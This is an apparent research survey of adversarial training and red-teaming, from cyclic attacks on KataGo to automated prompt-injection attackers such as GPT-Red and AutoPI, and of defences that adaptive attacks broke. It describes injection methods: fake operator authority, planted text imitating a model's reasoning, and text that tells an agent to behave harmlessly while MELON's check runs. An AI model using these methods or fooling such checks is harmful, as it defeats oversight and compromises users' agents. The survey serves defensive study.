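One explanation was that the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas. Such a network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails when the stones form a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

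The program had the same weakness. After further training, a cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The researchers also built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning and about to capture a ring. At 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the program correctly gave White only a 1.7% chance. The program also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger during training.

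With the architecture ruled out as the main cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. A program that plays only against itself may rarely form rings and so never learn to judge them.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had better results from a network that combines convolutional and transformer architectures. They played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70.4% of games against a convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. This is a large improvement, but they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's hardened networks had done even better against the same attacker before retrained attackers beat them.

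Their experiment also complicates the explanation based on self-play, because both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players and the convolutional one still usually lost. Rings may be too rare in normal Go, whether humans or programs are playing, for a network to learn about them.

### How much the training helped

Tseng and colleagues found that the defenses gave partial protection, although attacks still succeeded. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of games against undefended KataGo, while the best attacker against the ninth defender won 59%. Increasing search from 512 to 4,096 visits, which takes about eight times as much computation per move, reduced the first separate attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. The gift attack also became much less effective above about 1,000 visits.

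Extra search did not make the programs robust to their strongest attackers. As a baseline, the researchers measured how much extra search each program needed to beat a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Each hardened program needed more extra search than this to beat its strongest attacker. By this standard, the programs were fairly robust to the gift attacker and the first separate attacker, but not to the best cyclic attackers.

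Some attacks became difficult for people to carry out. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one cyclic attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He got the gift attack to work at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. However, he succeeded with another cyclic attack on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, so the difficulty of one attack is little assurance that others will be difficult too.

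The protection also made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. The ninth defender lost 66% of ordinary games to the version of KataGo it had started from, with both playing at 4,096 visits, although it remained far stronger than any person. None of the defended programs met the standard of human robustness, because an amateur who took over from the program at the right moment could still avoid the losing mistake.

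### Proposed remedies and KataGo since 2024

Defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may secure it completely. This would require much faster ways to find attacks, since finding them took most of the computation. One proposal is latent adversarial training, which looks for damaging changes to the network's internal state instead of complete attacks. Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be, but nine rounds were too few.

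They also propose training against a population of strategies, using policy-space response oracles or similar methods, which might lead a program to discover ring positions for itself. Another proposal is to keep updating the program while an attacker is learning to beat it. Every attacker in these experiments trained against a frozen opponent, so one that kept changing might be harder to exploit, provided the updates came quickly enough.

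Later accounts of Go programs still mention the weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as an example of imperfections in programs trained this way. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses circular groups among the problems that Go programs still struggle with.

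KataGo adopted a transformer design in summer 2026. According to *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that uses KataGo to review players' games, the new design produces stronger analysis and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results against cyclic attackers. The vision transformer's defeats are a reason to expect the weakness to survive, but the mixed network's results suggest that it may be smaller. Finding out would require training a new attacker against the current network, with a budget at least as large as the ninth attacker's.

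## Why the search for attacks leaves gaps

The attackers in the Go experiments kept finding cyclic attacks, and a defender that resisted one often lost to another. Any adversarial training can miss an attack that works because the attacker has no incentive to look for it or lacks the skill to write it, because the threat model excludes it, or because the judge counts it as a failed attack.

### Rewarding success narrows the search

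Most automated attackers earn a reward when an attack succeeds and nothing extra for finding a second way to succeed. As they train, they tend to settle on a few methods, a problem known as diversity collapse. For example, an attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AUTOPI* that Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red also used a narrower range of attacks when it trained against a single defender.

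Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found the same problem in AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains an attacker and a defender in alternation. It uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of attacks. In its basic form, GRPO compares each attack's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

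$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose four attacks in a group of 16 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success then has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The value for a success is the same whether it repeats the attacker's most common method or uses one it has never tried.

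A small difference in success rates can therefore make an attacker nearly abandon a good method. Suppose method A works 60% of the time and method B 50%. Training reinforces A as long as A beats the attacker's average success rate, so the attacker ends up using A almost exclusively. If B's share falls to one attack in 10,000 and the attacker writes 1,536 attacks per update, it tries B only about once every six or seven updates, and the defender gets almost no practice against B. Even if the defender learns to resist A, the attacker will be slow to discover that B now works better.

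Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that encourage the attacker to vary its wording. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording varied without changing the dominant strategy. The researchers think a remedy has to reward different strategies, because an attacker can reword the same trick indefinitely.

Their best defender, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, improved unevenly. Training cut the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts from 85.9% to 21.2%, but the rate for a collection of jailbreaks from real users fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks used in training may explain the smaller drop. They did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

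### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the narrowing with a measure fixed in advance. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker trained against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and was rewarded only when an attack succeeded. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and in each round the attacker was updated twice and the defender once.

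To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Another model converted every attack into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. If $d_b$ is the average distance between pairs of attacks written for request $b$, the share of the original diversity that remains is

$$\text{diversity retained}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

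In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the attacker retained about 60% of its original diversity. Tava counted a run as showing reduced diversity only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this share was below 0.75. The attacker's success rate also had to be at least ten percentage points higher than before training.

| | Diversity retained in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Requests on which the first attack succeeded |
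|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| After 4 rounds | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| After 8 rounds | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| After 12 rounds | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds. The success rates are for attacks on the original defender, so they show how the attacker changed without the effect of the defender's training. Diversity rose at first in two runs, reaching 1.66 times its starting level in one. A developer who checked only the first few updates could have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

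The experiment is small. Tava also decided when to stop it, partly because of budget, after seeing that all three runs were below the threshold at a checkpoint, so the confidence intervals overstate the certainty of the results. The attacks also grew longer during training, which affects the distances between them. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs retained 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their diversity, with intervals that extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. This is good evidence that the attacks became less varied, but weaker evidence that they lost a full quarter of their diversity.

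Runs with nearly equal scores also narrowed in different ways. By the last update, 79% of the successful attacks in the first run presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with 32% in the third run, where the other successes were spread over several methods. Distance between texts is a useful warning sign, but a developer also needs to know which methods the attacker has stopped using.

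Tava did not measure whether the narrowing harmed the defender. Damianakis and Psounis cite a prompt injection experiment in which narrowing probably did cause harm. Training on additional attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Attackers that are too weak or too similar

A weak attacker can leave a gap even if it tries many methods. When every attack in a GRPO group fails, all the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing from that group. At the start of Tava's runs, only 39% of groups contained both successes and failures.

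Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started from scratch, because blocking weak attacks is easier than finding new attacks. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. With this step, WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against the finished defender 21.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% without it. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the results without the step varied so much that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

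Removing a model's safety training does not make it a good attacker. Against GPT-4.1, an untrained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded on about 23% of harmful requests with a single message. A version that no longer refused did no better, at 22.5%, while AdvGRPO's training raised the rate to 79.1%. A stronger attacker produced a safer defender. Training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of an attacker half its size cut the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of disguised harmless requests that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

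An attacker built from the same model as the defender may share its blind spots. In Go, the attacker that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress, while much weaker players found ways to win. Language models may have similar gaps in languages they write poorly. The only threat that Sangfor's system failed to handle involved one of these languages. If neither the attacker nor the defender can write good examples in a language, the defender gets no useful training in it.

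### Attacks the rules exclude and failures the judge misses

Some attacks stay out of training because they fall outside the threat model. Damianakis and Psounis describe how Anthropic trained a model to recognize instructions planted in the results of tools such as web searches. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user pasted into the conversation. The model may have learned that tool results were suspicious and that text from the user was safe. An attacker that could only plant text in tool results would never have exposed this weakness, however many techniques it used.

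The judge can also cause the search to miss attacks, because the attacker learns only from the successes the judge detects. Suppose method B works 90% of the time but the judge detects only half of its successes, while method A works 60% of the time and the judge detects all of its successes. B then appears to work only 45% of the time. The attacker will drop B in favour of A, and the defender won't learn to resist B, the more effective method.

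Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed checks for ways of fooling their judge. The defender earns nothing if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in its reply are not Latin, because it might otherwise learn to avoid penalties by switching languages. The attacker's prompts also earn a separate score for how well they are written, which drops to zero if headings or lists suggest that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack. These checks cover tricks that developers have already thought of. Tava's judge could process only a limited amount of text, so replies were sometimes cut to fit, and it may have missed harmful material in the part that was removed.

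### Counting the techniques that work

An attack success rate measures how often an attacker succeeds, but not in how many different ways. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an automated attacker for prompt injection, to measure both. It uses their earlier taxonomy, which sorts injections by which part of the planted text the attacker changes to influence the model.

| What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
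|---|---|---|
| How strongly the text registers as an instruction | 7 | 26 |
| Where the text appears to come from | 5 | 14 |
| How easy the text is to read | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| The situation or role the model is in | 4 | 13 |
| The form the response should take | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 34 | 132 |

For each scenario, AutoPI has a language model write one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. A judge then diagnoses each failed injection, and AutoPI tries up to three variations that use the same sub-technique. After the first success, it moves to the next scenario. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques that succeeded at least once in the benchmark, and the same calculation works for classes and sub-techniques.

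Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies, Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets, and AutoDojo uses a language model to refine its attacks. The target was an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B, tested on 949 scenarios such as banking and travel tasks. In the last column of the table, each attacker's computing power, including any earlier training, is limited to about what AutoPI used for its full sweep. For the coverage figures, the other three attackers had more computing power than AutoPI.

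| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | Not run on all scenarios |
| AutoPI, refining one template | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's sweep, but with far fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim to some kind of authority. Its 84.1% success rate is the better measure of how easily a strong attacker can compromise the agent. The sweep may be more useful for training data, although Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on either set of attacks.

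The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI, because it searches with the same taxonomy that measures its coverage. To reduce this bias, a separate model labelled the techniques in every successful attack without being told which attacker had written it. Coverage also tends to grow with the number of successes. In equal samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead shrank, with an average of 22.9 techniques compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On a measure of text distance that did not use the taxonomy, AutoPI led clearly only in scenarios that a standard template had failed to break.

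AutoPI's sweep, the widest search, never succeeded with three techniques that worked for at least one of the other attackers. Six techniques worked only for the sweep, and together the four attackers succeeded with all 34. When an attacker has no success with a technique, the target may resist it, but the attacker may also have used it badly or not had the chance to try it. In this test, the same Qwen model wrote AutoPI's attacks, judged its failures and served as the target, so any blind spot in that model could have affected all three roles.

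### Why partial testing overstates robustness

An attacker needs only one class of attack that works. Let $w_k$ be the share of scenarios in which a defender withstands the best possible attacker that uses only class $k$. The defender's worst-class robustness is the lowest of these shares over the whole set of classes $K$. As Damianakis and Psounis point out, an evaluator who tests only a subset $T$ can overstate this figure but never understate it:

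$$\min_{k\in K} w_k\;\le\;\min_{k\in T} w_k$$

If the weakest class is in $T$, the two sides are equal. If it isn't, the lowest share in $T$ comes from another class and is at least as high as the weakest class's share. Suppose a defender withstands attacks from five classes in 70% to 90% of scenarios and from the sixth in 40%. Testing only the first five gives a worst result of 70% instead of the correct 40%. Adding a class to the test can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

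Damianakis and Psounis found that the usual benchmarks for agents cover only two to four of their six classes. If each class were equally likely to be the weakest, a benchmark with two classes would miss the weakest one two-thirds of the time, and a benchmark with four would miss it a third of the time.

Even testing every class of attack separately can make a defender look too strong, because a real attacker can choose a different class for each scenario. Suppose one class succeeds in half of the scenarios and another succeeds in the other half. The defender withstands each class 50% of the time, but an attacker that uses both can succeed in every scenario. The share of scenarios in which the defender withstands all classes cannot exceed the share in which it withstands the most successful class.

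These inequalities assume the best possible attacker in each class, but real searches are weaker. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model withstood a general adaptive attacker, allowed 150 attempts, in 60% of scenarios. It withstood an attacker limited to one technique, making planted text look like part of the conversation, in only 36%.

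The general attacker could also use this technique, so an ideal search would have done at least as well as the restricted one. The actual search did worse because it put too little effort into the technique or used it less well. A developer should therefore reserve some of the attack budget for searches restricted to a single technique, even if the general search already permits all of them.

### Ways to widen the search

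The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for using new techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a separate reward for strategies that differ from earlier ones, but "different" is difficult to define. If the reward depends on how much the text differs from earlier attacks, an attacker can earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its automated attacker for fundamentally different techniques instead of new wordings. Google has not published its list of techniques, so outsiders cannot compare its coverage with anyone else's.

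An attacker can explore without lowering its success rate much. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, another system for attacking agents, which succeeded 45.5% of the time when it concentrated on what already worked and 40.0% when it only explored. The exploring version found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, while the other found 24. The lower success rate is probably worth accepting for adversarial training, although the developer should also keep an attacker that aims only to succeed, to test how weak the defender is.

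Quality-diversity search is designed to find attacks that are varied as well as effective. Rainbow Teaming, for example, divides attacks into a grid by type of harm and style of attack, then looks for an effective attack for each cell. A new attack competes only with others in its cell. In the earlier example, method B would stay in the grid even though A works more often. The search can still fail to fill a cell, and the person who designs the grid decides which differences matter.

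Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest training the attacker against several defenders, which would make it less dependent on one model's flaws. Its attacks could then transfer better to other models, but they may not be more varied. If the reward is the average success rate across the defenders, the attacker should favour any single method that works on most of them. In Climbing the Hill, the attacker trained against a series of targets and still relied on authority claims in nearly every successful attack. A developer could instead give the attacker extra reward for beating a defender that its other methods cannot beat.

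Human testers can think of attacks that no automated attacker would have tried. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The prizes came to $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. Google also uses specialist human teams and catalogues the new kinds of attack that these teams and outside researchers find.

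People also repeat what works, and Damianakis and Psounis note that human-written attacks form clusters. A prize for each success would encourage this in the same way as a success-only reward. Organizers could reserve part of the prize money for methods that no one has submitted before. Judges, too, would have to decide what counts as a new method, but they could recognize one that is missing from every existing list.

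### Techniques nobody has named

Every measure of technique coverage depends on a list someone wrote. AutoPI's coverage of 31 out of 34 techniques gives no information about a 35th. A similar list for Go, written before anyone knew of the cyclic attack, might have included the trick that made KataGo pass too early. Once KataGo had a rule against passing early, a developer could have reported full coverage of the list, even though KataGo still lost to the cyclic attack, which wasn't on it.

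Labels can also hide a new technique. Tava sorted successful attacks by comparing them with seven short descriptions and had an "other" category for poor matches. None of the thousands of successes in the final comparison fell into that category. They may all have used familiar methods, or the matching rule may have been loose enough to assign an unfamiliar one to the nearest description. A Good-Turing estimate based on those labels would also miss any new technique that had been mislabeled.

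The search can also miss attacks that combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis found that a typical injection in existing collections uses three techniques from two classes, while AutoPI's instructions specify only one sub-technique at a time. The 34 techniques form 561 possible pairs, and the 132 sub-techniques form 8,646. A defender might resist two techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them. AutoPI also leaves out images, audio and strings of characters found by gradient search, and it does not choose where to place the injection.

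A developer can still use coverage to find known techniques that testing has missed. Coverage should be reported with the date and version of the list, since adding a technique may lower the same defender's coverage. It also helps to have people read the successful attacks that fit their labels worst. If they keep finding missing techniques that belong on the list, the list is still far from complete.

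## Whether defences hold against attacks they never met

An attack that the search missed is dangerous only if it works on the finished system. Training on some attacks may also protect the system against others, which would make gaps in the search matter less. If training protects only against the attacks it used, every gap could be a weakness.

There is good evidence on both sides, most of it about prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from an unusually strong automated attacker, and the model resisted many attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training. But most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once an attacker adapted to them.

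### What a developer can hold out

Held-out attacks can differ from training attacks in several ways. Suppose an email agent trains on 1,000 emails in which the planted instruction is disguised as a message from an administrator. Testing the agent on 100 more emails of this kind shows whether it has just memorised the first 1,000. Putting the same trick in calendar entries shows whether the agent recognises it in a new setting. Using emails that present the malicious step as part of the user's task, with no claim of authority, tests the agent against a new family of attacks.

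Each of these tests can use fixed attacks, which nobody has tuned to the agent being tested. A harder, adaptive version lets the attacker try an attack on the agent, see what happens and revise the attack. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case where the two versions gave different results. SecAlign's developers trained it on two simple types of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger types that were not in its training. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta SecAlign.

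### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In the self-play procedure that Wallace and colleagues describe, each round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result or the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
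2. The attacker drafts an attack, runs it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It can write code to test many variants at once.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automated checks reject it, with a reward of zero, if a real outsider could not have made that change.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the planted goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
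5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The second step makes the attacker much more efficient. In a separate experiment with a model that had no special training, revising one attack over many queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders reduced this problem, especially if the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack. When no single method beats every defender, the attacker has to look for each one's weakness.

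Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and reran the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which the researchers take as a sign of varied strategies. These failures are better evidence that the attacker adapts to its target, since an attack can also fail to transfer because its exact wording suits only one model.

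They also compared saved versions of the attacker and defender from a smaller self-play run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attacker does not seem to have cycled through the same strategies. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others. The defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily and ended higher than that of defenders trained against a frozen attacker.

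For the full run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red against the company's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run.

OpenAI tested its attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in scenarios recreated from the public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

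### What GPT-5.6 withstood

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training and then tested the model in several ways.

| What OpenAI held out | How the test differed from training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | Training used only the weaker half | Resisted between 50% and 89% across the first three tests |
| One dataset from each domain, such as web search | New tasks and scenarios in a familiar domain | |
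| All agentic coding tasks | No training attacks from this domain | |
| A live exercise in the contest scenarios | GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | Human authors, fixed attacks | No attacks succeeded |

The first three tests are the best evidence that the protection generalised. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6's scores on them rose during training, although the model never trained on those attacks. Training on weak attacks helped it resist stronger ones, and training in other domains helped it resist attacks in coding. However, between 11% and 50% of the held-out attacks still worked. OpenAI deliberately chose strong attacks for these tests, so ordinary attacks probably succeed less often.

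The live exercise is harder to interpret. Its 4% success rate is an average over attempts, and an attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about a third of the time. That rate also can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a percentage of scenarios, not attempts. But OpenAI ran the same exercise on each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the success rate fell with each new model. OpenAI also left out the extra safeguards around its products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

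The perfect score on human-written attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the contestants wrote those attacks to beat earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and lost capabilities, and says in its announcement that ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

### Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning

GPT-5.6 improved most on attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model may mistake planted text in the same style for a conclusion it has already reached. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

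An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attacks, and another research group found it independently at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues saw these attacks emerge only late in self-play, after simpler tricks such as pretending to issue new system instructions.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to put trusted instructions ahead of untrusted ones, but the model still failed on about 19 out of 20 attacks in the new class. Tests without that class could not have revealed this weakness. If a model resists 99% of the attacks in each of nine other classes, its average is 99%, and testing it on thousands more attacks from those classes would leave the average unchanged. Adding a tenth class, in which the model resists 5.2% of attacks, lowers the average to 89.6% and the worst-class result to 5.2%.

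The rise to 95.9% shows how well developers can repair a weakness after finding it. It does not show that GPT-5.6 can resist unfamiliar classes of attack, because OpenAI already knew about this one. The test attacks came from an attacker that had specialised in them, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written tests are closer to the attacks used in training. GPT-5.1's result is a better guide to what can happen when a model is first exposed to a strong new class of attack.

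### One attacker for both training and testing

GPT-Red supplied the attacks for GPT-5.6's training and for much of the testing, including the live exercise. If it never tries a certain kind of attack, that kind is missing from both the training and those tests. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. They also gave it less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Because GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, it may share blind spots with OpenAI's later models.

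Another problem is that GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 existed. It could revise individual attacks during the live exercise, but it had not trained against this defender. The same kind of test would have made the hardened KataGo look secure, since the original cyclic attacker beat it only after retraining. The figure of under 4% is therefore a lower bound on what a retrained attacker could achieve, as with any estimate of exploitability. OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack comes in the user's message, but that figure has the same limitation.

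Outsiders have published little about attacks on GPT-5.6 since its release in July 2026. Damianakis and Psounis mention that Climbing the Hill trained its attacker against commercial models up to GPT-5.6 Terra, one version of the model. Reinforcement learning needs at least occasional successes, so some of the attacker's attempts on Terra probably worked, but they give no success rate. FAR.AI's tests did not break another version, GPT-5.6 Sol, but those tests concerned universal jailbreaks, a different threat.

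### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The most extensive evidence that defences don't generalise to new attacks comes from Nasr and colleagues. For each of 12 defences, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the figures below come from different tests and can't be used to rank the defences.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
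|---|---|---|
| Adds or rearranges instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
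| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to planted text. When Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search a description of MELON, the search soon found attacks that told the agent to behave harmlessly in the second run.

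The developers of the three defences that train the model used a mixture of templates and automated searches to produce training attacks, and expected the protection to carry over to new ones. Nasr and colleagues' attacks usually got through by making planted text look as if it came from the system's operator. This idea was already familiar, and Nasr and colleagues stress that they did not need a fundamentally new attack. They adapted existing methods to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power.

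GPT-5.6 may have done better because its training attacks came from a much stronger attacker. Milad Nasr is an author of both papers, so OpenAI's team knew how the earlier defences had failed. But OpenAI has not published a comparable test of GPT-5.6 in which several kinds of attacker, including people, each adapt to the finished model.

### When training attacks are too alike

Adversarial training can also protect a model against most unfamiliar attacks while leaving it weak against some. This happened in the experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, where one unseen family of attacks became more successful after training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, as a pilot study in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They combined fixed attack templates with attacks from RL-Hammer,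 an attacker rewarded only for success. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates.

The full results are more favourable than the figure Damianakis and Psounis quote. In the last column, the defender also learned to reason about each action before taking it.

| | Before training | After training | After training with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of one unseen family | 25.7% | 30.7% | Not given |
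| Average success rate of unseen fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Success rate of an adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

Training reduced the average success rate of unseen attacks by more than a third, although one family succeeded more often. That rise could be chance. He and colleagues tested fixed attacks on 420 cases, and two separate samples of that size would differ by this much about one time in ten even if the true success rate had not changed. The baseline also seems to be a model with no adversarial training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding RL-Hammer's attacks. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that narrow training makes a model worse, though it is good evidence that protection can be uneven.

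Having the defender reason before each action about whether it follows from the user's request made a larger difference. An attacker can keep rewording planted text but cannot change what the user asked for, so a defender that relies on the request has less need to recognise each new wording. This may be a more promising way to make defences generalise than collecting more attacks, although the adaptive search still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases.

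RETA, the full defence from He and colleagues, adds reinforcement learning and more varied training attacks. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two models. But these attacks may have been fairly weak. Against Meta SecAlign, MELON and PIGuard, the attacks He and colleagues used succeeded at most 50% of the time, while those Nasr and colleagues used succeeded 96%, 95% and 71% of the time, respectively. The two teams used different models and test cases, which may explain part of the gap. Until someone runs the stronger attacks on RETA, it is hard to say how much of the low success rate is due to the defence.

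### A weakness that the main tests did not cover

Anthropic's experience shows that a model can do well on new attacks and still be weak in an area that got little attention in training. During training, Anthropic plants prompt injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a prompt.

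Damianakis and Psounis connect this weakness to training that taught early versions to recognize injections in tool results. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a summary of the report by the technology site Digital Matters, the released model is worse in this respect than both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The site found no figure for how much worse.

When an agent fetches a web page, the software marks the page as coming from a tool. If a user pastes the same page into a message, the marker is missing, so the model has to infer from the text alone which part is the user's request.

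Opus 5.5 nevertheless tied for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on a Gray Swan benchmark, as Digital Matters notes. Anthropic found the weakness by testing pasted text directly.

Anthropic also offers developers a partial remedy that needs no further training. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* advises them to mark pasted text in users' messages, which gives the model some of the missing information. This helps only when the developer's software can tell which text the user pasted.

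### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

Whether a defence can resist attacks that nobody has invented yet depends partly on how new those attacks will be. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2025 paper by Dabas and colleagues, proposes that jailbreaks that look new mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. For example, someone might combine two tricks that others had used separately, such as using a fictional setting and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts.

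If this is right, developers have a much shorter list to cover. Twenty skills can form 1,350 attacks that use one, two or three skills each. A defender that learned the 20 skills and how they combine might resist most of these attacks without training on each one.

Dabas and colleagues tested the idea with dictionary learning, a technique that describes many examples as combinations of a few shared components. They found that skills from earlier attacks often explained later attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that Dabas's team also compared training sets of the same size and found that covering more skills made a model more robust to unseen jailbreaks.

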